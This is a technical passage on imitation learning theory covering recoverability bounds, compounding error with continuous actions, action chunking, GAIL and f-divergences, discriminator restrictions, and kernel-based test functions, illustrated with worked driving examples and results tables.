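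Swamy and colleagues make this precise with a definition. An expert and a class of action-value functions are together H-recoverable if, for every state s, action a and function f in the class,

| f(s, a) − f(s, π_E) | < H

A sufficient condition, up to constants, is that the expert can recover from any single action within H steps, so that one arbitrary action followed by H − 1 expert actions leads to the same distribution of states as H expert actions.

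H depends on both the expert and the class of test functions. Suppose the car brushes a guardrail and the driver, who is the expert, steers away at once. If the class contains only rewards for the car's position, the mistake affects the reward for about one step. If the class also contains a reward that penalizes a scratched car, the mistake counts at every step to the end of the trip, and H is of order T with the same driver. Adding test functions to be safe may therefore weaken the on-policy guarantee. H is also of order T if the class contains only the position rewards but the driver responds to any contact by parking on the shoulder for the rest of the trip.

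The idea goes back to Ross and colleagues, who assumed that a wrong action in any state the learner reaches raises the expert's expected future cost by at most a constant u. They proved that a learner that disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of its own steps has a total cost at most uTε above the expert's. The proof follows that of the performance difference lemma. Their u applies only to the true cost, whereas H has to cover every function in the class. They also describe when u stays small. If the effect of a disturbance decays at rate δ per step under the expert's control, u is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), which is about 10.5 for δ = 0.1, regardless of the task's length.

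Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, compare three small tasks that differ only in how long the expert needs to recover. They consider a learner whose policy class does not contain the expert, so that some error ε always remains. The extra cost can then grow as follows:

| Method | Recovery in one step | Recovery in k steps | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
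| Behavioral cloning | T²ε | T²ε | T²ε |
| FAIL | Tε | T²ε | T²ε |
| DAgger | Tε | kTε | T²ε |

Only DAgger benefits from slow recovery, and in the last column even an expert who answers every question doesn't help.

### Why a constant matching error can be hard to reach

UNICYCLE, another task from Swamy and colleagues, illustrates the last column. As in the earlier example of the road and the ditch, one wrong action leaves the car in a bad state permanently. Each step in that state has a cost of 1.

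A learner that takes the wrong action with probability 0.01 per step spends about 37 of 100 steps in the bad state, by the same sum as before. It makes no difference whether the engineer trained it on reward moments, on off-policy values or with an expert at its side. There is only one action in the bad state, so the expert has no advice to give there. The time lost grows quickly with the length of the task:

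| Steps T | Expected steps in the bad state |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 900 |

From 10 to 100 steps, the loss grows more than eighty-fold. After that, its growth slows, because a learner cannot lose more than the whole trip. The loss grows quadratically only while εT is well below 1. Beyond that range, the quadratic bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

This is consistent with the linear bound for reward moments, because the bound assumes that the learner has reached a given ε, and a learner with an action error of 0.01 has not reached a small ε. To keep the time in the bad state at 1 percent of the trip, it can take the wrong action only about once in 5,000 steps when T = 100, and about once in 50,000 when T = 1,000. Keeping the matching error constant under reward moments can therefore require an action error that shrinks like 1/T. Swamy and colleagues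 draw the same conclusion and add that this can be hard to achieve in practice.

### Comparing the three errors

The figures 0.1, 10 and 0.5 compare the three kinds of moments at the same ε. But each ε is a fraction of a different maximum, and one policy can have three very different values of it. Take the UNICYCLE learner with an action error of 0.01 over 100 steps, and allow every test function in the range:

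| | Reward moments | Off-policy values | On-policy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible mismatch per step | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| This learner's worst mismatch per step | 0.74 | 2 | 1.27 |
| Matching error ε | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.0063 |
| Resulting bound on the gap | 74 | 200 | 127 |

The actual gap is 37 for a cost of 1 per bad step, and 74 for the worst reward between −1 and 1. The matching errors differ by a factor of almost 60, but the bounds differ by a factor of less than 3. Reward matching still gives the best bound, and the off-policy bound is no better than the trivial bound of 200, the largest possible gap. But reward matching loses most of the advantage it has at equal ε when the methods are compared on the same policy. Values of ε read off training curves are therefore not comparable across methods.

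The factor H also depends on a convention. Swamy and colleagues divide all value functions by 2T, so that they lie between −1/2 and 1/2. They then assume that the optimizer's error is proportional to the range of the payoff, which for on-policy values is H/2T. If the optimizer instead reached the same absolute error on every payoff, the argument would give 2εT² for on-policy values as well, and H would not appear. So the bound εHT requires training to a finer tolerance when mistakes do less harm. This requirement is reasonable, because an error of a fixed size matters more on a smaller scale, but recoverability alone does not ensure that training meets it.

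These bounds cover only the optimizer's error, because they use exact averages over the expert's behavior and assume that the learner's policy class includes the expert. A learner with N recordings can match them almost perfectly while the recordings differ from the driver's long-run averages. If that difference is at most a fraction η of the maximum for every test function, the total matching error is at most ε + η, and the same factors of T and H multiply both terms. The bounds don't show how η falls with N or how much computation the search needs. Reward matching may have to consider exponentially many action sequences to reach a small ε.

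### Continuous actions

In the examples so far, the learner either takes the driver's action or doesn't. When the action is turning a steering wheel, the learner is almost always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such small errors can grow exponentially with T when a learner has only demonstrations.

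Their main theorem concerns tasks that look easy. The expert is deterministic, and both its policy and the environment change smoothly with the state. The system is also stable, with the expert's control and without any control: if someone nudges the car, the effect of the nudge shrinks by a constant factor at each later step. In the family of tasks that they construct, a learner can reduce its action error in the expert's states, added up over the trip, to some small number e that falls with the amount of data. Yet for any method that returns a smooth policy without memory, there is a task in the family on which the extra cost is at least of order 1.05^T · e, up to a fixed ceiling. (The policy may add random noise, as long as the noise is the same in every state.)

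The factor 1.05^T is about 131 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. In the same units, the quadratic bound multiplies the error summed over the trip by T, which gives factors of 100 and 200.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look the same in the recordings. The state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the action of two numbers, u and v. One version of their example is

System 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, next y = −0.75x + v

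System 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, next y = v

Left alone (u = v = 0), both systems settle at zero. The expert in System 1 plays u = −1.5x − 0.75y, and the expert in System 2 plays u = 0.875x − 0.75y. Each expert brings x to zero in one step. But if x is already zero in every recording, both experts play u = −0.75y, and the learner cannot tell which system it is in.

A learner that imitates this and responds linearly to x plays u = ax − 0.75y for some number a. Each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.875 in System 2. These multipliers differ by 2.375, so one of them has an absolute value of at least 1.1875. In that system, an initial error of 0.001 in x grows to about 1 within 40 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not match the expert's recorded actions.

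In the full construction, the initial error comes from a different region of the state space, where the expert's action depends on a curve that no learner can recover exactly from finitely many samples. Simchowitz and colleagues extend the argument from linear policies to smooth ones. Because the argument restricts only the policy the learner outputs, it covers inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning. It holds even if the learner knows the cost function, as long as the learner never interacts with the environment.

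All of this is consistent with the quadratic bound, which is useful only when ε is small. For the class of all functions between −T and T, ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this probability can be impossible to make small when actions are continuous. If the expert's action is an unknown function of one variable with slope at most 1, then N exact samples are enough to learn it with an average error of about 1/N, but in the worst case the learner's guess is exactly right with probability zero. Then ε = 1 and the bound is 2T², which is more than the largest possible gap.

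One possible response is to narrow the class to action-values that change gradually with the action. If their slope is at most L, the values of two actions a distance d apart differ by at most Ld, and the off-policy comparison bounds the gap by L times the summed action error. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the framework of Swamy and colleagues. When the learner's own policy keeps the system stable, L has a bound that does not depend on T. However, a learner that doesn't know the dynamics cannot check this, and in one of the two systems above L grows like 1.1875^T, so the exponential growth is now in the function class instead of the matching error.

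On-policy value moments have a better bound because they use the expert's action-values, and the expert keeps the system stable. For continuous actions, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for recoverability, which is that the expert's action-values have a slope of at most H in the action. If this holds and the expert corrects the learner in the states the learner reaches, the gap is at most H times the summed action error in those states, with no exponential factor. The bound for reward moments doesn't depend on the type of action. The exponential results are about learning from demonstrations alone.

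### Ways around exponential growth

The lower bound for stable systems applies only to smooth policies without memory, so a policy that has memory or isn't smooth can avoid it. In the example, a learner that alternates between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875 brings x to zero within two steps in both systems, because one of the two values is always right. Choosing between them at random also works with high probability. Simchowitz and colleagues also trained several kinds of policies on their hard task. With ordinary cloning, the policy performed worse on the task as training went on, even though its error on held-out recordings fell. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise and can represent several distinct choices, did better. Policies that also committed to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth.

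If the system is unstable without the expert's control, no such trick is enough. For these tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of order 2^T · e, up to a ceiling, for every method that uses only expert trajectories, including methods whose policies use memory and randomness. The number of dimensions the proof needs grows with the logarithm of T and is about 43 for T = 100. But they also prove that if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path, the error of smooth cloning grows only linearly with T, even if the system is unstable without the expert.

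*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) turns both observations into general guarantees. For systems that are stable on their own, it analyzes action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries it out without observing the state in between. During a chunk, the learner's feedback cannot amplify its errors, and the system's own stability shrinks them. If the chunks are long enough, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times the squared action error on the demonstrations, whatever the length of the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. Predicting a chunk and carrying out only its first action doesn't help.

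For unstable systems, data collection changes instead. While the expert demonstrates, someone adds small random disturbances to the actions sent to the machine, but records the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small errors in the directions where errors would grow most. Some demonstrations must stay free of noise, because disturbed trajectories drift away from the ones the learner should reproduce. Unlike in DAgger, the expert gives all the demonstrations before training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this approach with enough noise did about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly.

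Another common practice is to sort continuous actions into a finite number of bins. This makes exact agreement possible again, but the machine now carries out a representative action from the bin instead of the expert's own, and more data cannot remove the resulting error. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026), this error grows only polynomially with T if the dynamics are stable and the policy's bin probabilities change gradually with the state. Errors can still compound exponentially if the only restriction is a limit on the slope of a deterministic policy.

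It is less clear how often error grows exponentially on real robots. The popularity of action chunking doesn't establish that such growth is common, because *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that chunks succeed mainly for a different reason, the expert's use of memory. The study trained diffusion policies on four simulated manipulation tasks with at least 200 demonstrations each, and varied how many predicted actions the robot carried out before taking a new observation. When the expert's actions depended only on the current state, observing after every action worked best. Longer chunks helped when the expert relied on memory and the policy saw only the last two frames. On a furniture assembly task, measures against compounding error, including expert corrections, mattered much less than whether the expert used memory. Zhang and colleagues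 had seen chunks help on a tool-hanging task even with an expert that used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small amount of training data may have inflated compounding error there, or that the expert's success rate of about 70 percent may have distorted the demonstrations, since keeping only successful runs can make an expert appear to use memory.

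## From hand-chosen features to a trained discriminator

The bound for reward moments grows only linearly with the length of the task, but it requires the test functions to include the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's test functions were weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features. Adversarial imitation instead trains a neural network to find differences between the learner and the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that the two approaches solve the same problem with different penalties on the test function.

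### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s during a trip. It determines the expected total of every test function:

J(π, f) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) f(s, a), summed over all states and actions

(Ho and Ermon use an endless task and give later steps less weight, but the finite version works in the same way.) In the earlier three-step example, the driver always goes straight and the learner swerves into a ditch with probability 0.1 at each step on the road. Their occupancy measures are:

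| | Straight on the road | Swerve on the road | Wait in the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner | 2.439 | 0.271 | 0.29 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.561 + 0.271 + 0.29 = 1.122, which is the worst-case gap found earlier for rewards between −1 and 1.

We can also recover the policy from the counts. The learner is on the road 2.71 times and goes straight 2.439 times, so it goes straight with probability 0.9. If the state includes the step number, each valid occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, except for the policy's choices in states it never reaches. A measure is valid if no count is negative and the visits to each state equal the arrivals from the step before. These conditions are linear, so the average of two valid measures is also valid, and searching for a policy becomes a convex problem.

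### One objective with a replaceable penalty

Ho and Ermon write the test function as a cost c, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The learner's excess cost over the expert is Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c. A penalty ψ(c) makes some costs less attractive to the second player and can exclude others by being infinite. The largest excess cost after subtracting the penalty is

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of [ Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) ]

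The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. The learner then solves

min over π of [ ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − λ Ent(π) ]

where Ent(π), the causal entropy, is the expected sum of −log π(a|s) over the trip. It measures how random the policy's choices are, and λ sets the size of the bonus for randomness.

The traditional route first uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a cost under which the expert does better than other policies, then uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy for that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that, with the same penalty and entropy bonus, this route produces the same policy as the single minimization above. The objective is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so the order of minimization and maximization does not affect its value. The cost from the first stage and the policy from the direct minimization therefore form a saddle point, where neither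 side can improve alone. The entropy bonus makes the objective strictly convex in the occupancy measure, so this policy is the only best one for that cost, and the second stage must find it. A learner that only needs to act can skip the separate search for a cost.

If ψ is constant, every cost is equally acceptable. An arbitrarily large cost can then multiply any difference between the two occupancy measures, so ψ* is infinite unless the measures are equal. Requiring equality is too strict for real data, because a finite set of recordings from a large environment contains almost none of the possible states. The learner would have to avoid all the others, including harmless ones that the driver happened not to visit.

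### Linear features as a special case

Now let ψ(c) be 0 for costs in a chosen class C and infinite for all others. The penalty disappears from the formula, leaving

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c in C of Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c

which is the matching game for reward moments. If C contains the weighted sums w·φ(s, a) with weight vectors of length at most 1, this is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and the maximum is the length of μ(π) − μ_E. If the weights must instead be nonnegative and sum to 1, as in Syed and Schapire's method, the maximum is the largest excess on any single feature.

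### Taking small steps on the linear problem

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem each time the weights change. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, replaced this with small changes to a neural-network policy. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and average its features.
2. Set w = (μ(π) − μ_E) / ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖, which is the worst cost in the class. For the earlier car with feature expectations (6, 3) and the driver with (8, 1), w is (−0.707, 0.707), so keeping to the lane lowers the cost and following closely raises it.
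3. Change the policy slightly to reduce this cost, using a policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they lead to lower cost later.

Near the current policy, the worst-case gap changes at the same rate as the gap under the current worst cost, so a small step that reduces one also reduces the other. Gradient estimates are noisy, so a second version of the algorithm uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy's action probabilities can move in one round. This version also updates w during the step without driving the car again.

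The method is only guaranteed to find a local optimum. But on 64 × 64 grid worlds, its policies reached at least 98 percent of the performance of a method that finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, while the global method took 10.

Ho and colleagues also trained a policy on a driving simulator, giving it 610 numbers from simulated range and speed sensors. In the aggressive style, the human averaged 158.2 km/h and the policy 147.8. In the evasive style, the human averaged 149.5 and the policy 110.4, while a competing method with a full model of the environment reached 150.1. The policy's 39 km/h gap in the evasive style is large, though Ho and colleagues described the learned driving as similar to the human's. They suggested that a class of costs able to distinguish any two occupancy measures would make exact imitation possible.

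### How entropy selects one policy

Many policies can have the same feature expectations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses the most random of them.

Suppose a driver passes a tree on the left in 80 percent of trips. If no feature records the side, every split between left and right matches the driver's feature averages, and the entropy term selects 50 percent each. If the engineer adds a feature that is 1 when the car passes on the left, the learner has to go left 80 percent of the time.

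That requirement also determines a reward. With reward w for going left, 0 for going right and an entropy bonus of strength 1, the best policy goes left with probability e^w/(1 + e^w). This is 0.8 when w = log 4, or about 1.39. Inverse reinforcement learning finds this weight, and reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus recovers the 80 percent policy from it.

The match is exact only if the class of rewards allows large enough weights. If w can be at most 1, the learner goes left in only 73 percent of trips, because a more uneven choice would lose more in entropy than it would gain in matching. Ho and Ermon note that multiplying every cost in the class by a larger constant weakens the entropy term. In this example, any upper limit on w of 1.39 or more restores the exact match.

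The entropy term also fits into the two-player game. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2023) adds it when the policy player responds to the chosen reward. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) uses a more general term that keeps the learner close to a reference policy, which might come from behavioral cloning. If the reference policy chooses all actions with equal probability, this term is the same as the entropy bonus.

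### GAIL's penalty and its classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted to allow nearly any cost without requiring an exact match on every state. Their penalty for GAIL accepts only negative costs and averages a function g over the expert's behavior:

ψ_GA(c) = Σ ρ_E(s, a) g(c(s, a)), where g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c)

To see what this penalty does, write c = log D, where D(s, a) lies between 0 and 1. The contribution of one state and action to ψ* is then

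(ρ_π − ρ_E) log D + ρ_E [ log D + log(1 − D) ] = ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D)

This is the usual training objective for a classifier, if D is the estimated probability that the state and action came from the learner. (Much modern code uses the opposite labels, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out.) The classifier is GAIL's discriminator. For a given policy, the best one is

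D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E)

Dividing the occupancy measures by T turns them into probability distributions P and Q. With the best D, the objective equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, apart from a constant:

JS(P, Q) = KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Here KL(P, M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/M) under P. (Many texts define JS as half this sum.)

In the three-step example, D is 0.45 for going straight and 1 for swerving or waiting in the ditch. The learner's reward is −log D, which is 0.80 for going straight and 0 for the other two. Once the learner matches the driver, D is 0.5 for every state and action they visit, so all of the driver's actions earn the same reward.

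GAIL alternates between improving the discriminator and taking a TRPO step with the policy, as in the linear method, but with a neural network in place of the closed-form weights. Ho and Ermon compared it with cloning and the two linear methods on nine control tasks. The average scores on four simulated robots, with the smallest number of demonstrations tested, were:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
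|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

Feature matching worked well enough on Hopper, but on Ant it did worse than random actions, which scored −70. Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL also needed many environment steps, including 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon said GAIL needed a number of steps comparable to that for training the expert with the true reward.

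### Two families of distances

GAIL is often grouped with methods that match reward moments, and Swamy and colleagues cautiously say that it solves their reward game "or a related game". Its loss is not an IPM but an f-divergence, a distance that depends on the ratio of the two distributions:

D_h(P, Q) = 𝔼_Q[ h(P/Q) ], where h is convex and h(1) = 0

Both families fit one formula, which Sriperumbudur and colleagues use to compare them:

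max over f in F of ( 𝔼_P[f] − 𝔼_Q[h*(f)] )

For an IPM, h*(f) is f, and the engineer chooses the class F. For an f-divergence, F contains every function, and the engineer chooses h. The total variation distance is provably the only useful distance in both families. The other distance they share is 0 for equal distributions and infinite otherwise, which corresponds to Ho and Ermon's constant penalty.

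A small f-divergence still limits the imitation gap. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gap is at most T times the total variation distance (here the sum of absolute differences between P and Q). Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by a square root of the KL divergence. Applying it to both halves of JS gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T √JS(P, Q)

In the three-step example, JS is 0.139 and the bound is 2.24, about twice the worst-case gap of 1.122. Like the bound for reward moments, this one is linear in T. Because of the square root, though, reducing it by a factor of 10 requires a divergence 100 times smaller. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves such linear bounds for GAIL with several f-divergences. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) describes the best possible inequality of this kind between any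 f-divergence and any integral probability metric.

### Estimation and saturation

For a fixed test function, an IPM compares two ordinary averages, which are easy to estimate from samples. Some f-divergence methods use quantities that are harder to estimate. Swamy and colleagues point to a formula for the KL divergence that averages e^f instead of f. Suppose f is 10 in a state that turns up once in 1,000 samples, and 0 elsewhere. The true average of e^f is about 23, but about 90 percent of the time a set of 100 samples misses that state and gives an estimate of 1. The same samples give an estimate of 0 for the average of f, which is close to the true value of 0.01. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this problem helps explain why ValueDICE sometimes does worse than cloning.

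GAIL avoids the exponential, but its discriminator can still underestimate the divergence. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) explains that a trained network provides only a lower bound, which is tight if the network can represent the best possible test function. An IPM's definition includes the restricted function class, so the restriction causes no error. But if the class consists of neural networks, training may fail to find the function that gives the largest gap. A small measured gap can then mean either that the policy is good or that the discriminator is weak.

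The two families can also behave differently when the learner and the expert never visit the same states. Suppose the driver always stays in the center of the lane, and the learner is always 10 centimeters to the right. JS is then at its maximum, 2 log 2 or about 1.39, and would still be if the learner were 2 meters to the right. If the test functions can change by at most 1 per meter, as in the Wasserstein distance, the IPM is 0.1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Total variation is also an IPM, but it has the same value in both cases, so the advantage comes from limiting the slope of the test functions.

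Saturation can stop the learner from improving, because the expected policy gradient is zero if a perfect discriminator gives all the learner's actions the same reward. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes this problem. In its experiments on adversarial motion priors, a related method for imitating recorded movement, the discriminator's predictions were unstable and changed abruptly. A discriminator that has not yet perfectly separated the two sets of data can still guide the policy, which is one reason engineers restrict the discriminator.

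With an f-divergence, the engineer doesn't need to know which features matter, and standard classification methods can train the discriminator. The choice of divergence also affects what an imperfect learner does. If some demonstrations pass a tree on the left and others on the right, a learner that can't represent both routes has to compromise. According to *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, minimizing KL(P, Q), where P is the learner's distribution and Q is the expert's, makes the learner settle safely on some of the demonstrated routes. Minimizing KL(Q, P) or the Jensen-Shannon divergence often produced unsafe behavior.

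### Changing the reward

Engineers can keep GAIL's classifier and change how its output becomes a reward. Let ℓ = log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which a perfect classifier would reveal. Common choices are:

| Method | Reward | Divergence it minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | JS |
| AIRL | ℓ | KL from learner to expert |
| FAIRL | −ℓe^ℓ | KL from expert to learner |

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared these rewards and more than 50 other design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, and GAIL's worked best with human demonstrations. FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others, perhaps because its exponential term can become very large.

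They also found that part of GAIL's apparent success could come from the sign of its reward. In tasks where the episode ends when the robot falls, an always-positive reward favors staying upright, whether or not the robot moves like the expert. GAIL's reward did much better than the others on tasks with episodes of varying length, but this advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state, an artificial state that represents the time after an episode ends and has its own learned reward.

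Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to search for a better reward. It proposed formulas, and the researchers kept those whose trained policies came closest to the expert's behavior. After 200 candidates, the best was

½ sigmoid(ℓ) (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

At ℓ = −2, which is typical of nearly random behavior, this reward is 0.002, while GAIL's is 0.127. Chirra and colleagues argue that GAIL gives poor actions too much reward, which makes its training signal noisy. Their method, DAIL, outperformed GAIL on average on both sets of test tasks, but its reward does not correspond to an f-divergence, so it lacks the guarantees above.

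### Restricting the discriminator

Orsini and colleagues also compared ways to keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate or memorizing the demonstrations. Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer of the network can amplify its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning, did about as well as a gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. On the four easiest tasks, the learner did very well without any of these methods. A very low discriminator learning rate, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, could partly replace them.

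This ranking did not carry over to a later comparison. Chirra and colleagues tested GAIL and DAIL on three simple video games, using settings from Orsini's study. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert 1, the averages were:

| Restriction | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus for the discriminator | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.32 | 0.80 |
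| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL did worst here with spectral normalization and best with no restriction. The researchers had developed DAIL's reward on one of the three games, so the table is better evidence of how much the restrictions interact with the reward and the task than of which method is better.

### Other changes to GAIL

GAIL needs a lot of interaction with the environment, so engineers replaced TRPO with off-policy reinforcement learning, which reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. Orsini and colleagues found that this was necessary to learn from a reasonable number of steps. In their experiments, starting from a cloned policy usually helped very little, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The cloned policy quickly got worse because it was trained against a discriminator that had not yet learned anything.

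*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) changed the discriminator's inputs from state-action pairs to pairs of successive states, so the learner can use demonstrations without recorded actions. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a later method that also replaces the Jensen–Shannon loss with a Wasserstein loss to make training more stable.

Leaving out the actions can help with human demonstrations, even when the actions are available. On two robot-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, Orsini and colleagues got better results when the discriminator received only states. The human demonstrations varied in length, while the learner always had 200 steps, so it may have had to make similar movements at a different speed. Human data also worked better with smaller discriminators and stronger restrictions on them. Two tasks are too few to establish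 a general rule, but these differences suggest that testing only on demonstrations from trained agents is not enough when choosing a discriminator for human data.

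## Kernels and learned features as the class of test functions

A neural-network discriminator can detect almost any difference between the learner and the driver, but it is hard to train. With Abbeel and Ng's weighted features, a formula gives the test function on which the learner and the driver differ most, but an engineer has to choose the features by hand. Kernels and learned features are attempts to search a large class of test functions just as easily.

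Errors arise when the class of test functions is too small to contain the true reward, or so large that it includes functions that respond to chance patterns in the recorded demonstrations.

### What a missing reward costs

If the closest function f in the class F is within δ of the reward r everywhere, the difference between them adds at most 2δT to the bound. With δ = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 2 reward units, compared with a largest possible gap of 200 for the trip.

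This bound is too pessimistic if f is wrong in only a few places. Suppose the reward r is 1 inside the lane and −1 outside it, while every function in F changes gradually. The best f might fall from 1 to −1 across a strip 20 centimeters wide, where it is wrong by up to 1. Then δ = 1 and the bound is useless. But the extra gap is also at most the sum of |r − f| over the driver's trip plus the same sum over the learner's. If the driver spends one step in the strip and the learner two, the extra gap is at most 3.

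The learner's part of that sum can grow during training because no test function in F penalizes the learner for going where f is wrong.

### What an oversized class costs

Suppose that on each of ten recorded trips the driver follows one car, and that F has a test function for each possible last digit of that car's license plate. Each digit should appear once on average, but there is a 60 percent chance that some digit appears three times or more. If that digit is 7, the learner has to look for cars whose plates end in 7 to match the corresponding moment.

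Like 2δT, the largest such accident in F, measured per step and multiplied by T, adds to the bound. Enlarging F reduces 2δT but increases the accident term.

### Kernels and the witness function

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two points are. Here a point is a state together with an action. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / σ )

The kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar.

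A kernel also defines a class of functions, the weighted sums of similarities

f(z) = c_1 k(x_1, z) + … + c_n k(x_n, z)

for any points x_i and weights c_i, together with the limits of such sums. This class is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k. The size of f is its norm, where ‖f‖² is the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs, and the unit ball contains the functions with norm at most 1. The space has an inner product with the property that f(z) = ⟨f, k(z, ·)⟩, so evaluating f at a point is a linear operation, as it is for weighted features.

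Let P and Q be the distributions of the driver's and learner's points, averaged over the steps of a trip. Write μ_P(z) for the average of k(x, z) when x comes from P, and define μ_Q in the same way. Then

𝔼_P[f] − 𝔼_Q[f] = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩ ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when f points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q. The largest difference over the unit ball is therefore ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. This is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the function that attains it, (μ_P − μ_Q)/‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, is the witness function. Expanding the square gives a formula that needs only similarities between samples:

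MMD² = 𝔼[k(x, x′)] + 𝔼[k(y, y′)] − 2 𝔼[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ come from the driver and y and y′ from the learner.

For example, suppose a point is just the car's position across the road in meters. The driver's recordings contain positions 0 and 1, the learner's contain 2 and 3, and σ = 1. Points one meter apart have similarity 0.37, and points two meters apart have 0.02. The average similarity is 0.684 among the driver's points, 0.684 among the learner's, and 0.101 between the two sets. So MMD² = 0.684 + 0.684 − 0.202 = 1.166, and the MMD is 1.08. Before dividing by the norm, the witness is

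| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ_P − μ_Q | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.49 | −0.67 |

Using the witness as a reward draws the learner toward the driver's positions and away from its own. In this table, the witness averages 0.58 over the driver's positions and −0.58 over the learner's, and the difference is again MMD².

If the true reward has norm B, the imitation gap is at most B · T · MMD. Swamy and colleagues note that their bounds extend to spaces of this kind, including infinite-dimensional ones. However, B can be large when the reward changes sharply. With the Gaussian kernel, a function of norm B can change by at most B√(2 − 2k(x, y)) between x and y, so a reward that drops from 1 to −1 within 10 centimeters needs a norm of at least 14 when σ = 1. A smoother function with a smaller norm can be used in place of the reward. If the two differ by at most δ at any point, the substitution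 adds a term of 2δT to the bound.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The next table gives the MMD between the driver's positions, 0 and 1, and four learners, for three bandwidths.

| Learner's positions | σ = 0.01 | σ = 1 | σ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.436 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.089 |
| −1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.003 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the narrowest kernel, every learner that misses the driver's exact positions gets an equally bad score, so small improvements don't change the score. The widest kernel compares little more than the two average positions, so it barely detects the error of the learner at −1 and 2, which has the right average but strays too far to both sides.

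The middle bandwidth works when the learner is near the driver but fails when it is far away. For the learner at 10 and 11, the witness is negative around the learner's own positions and close to zero on both sides of them, so moving away from the driver increases its reward as much as moving toward him.

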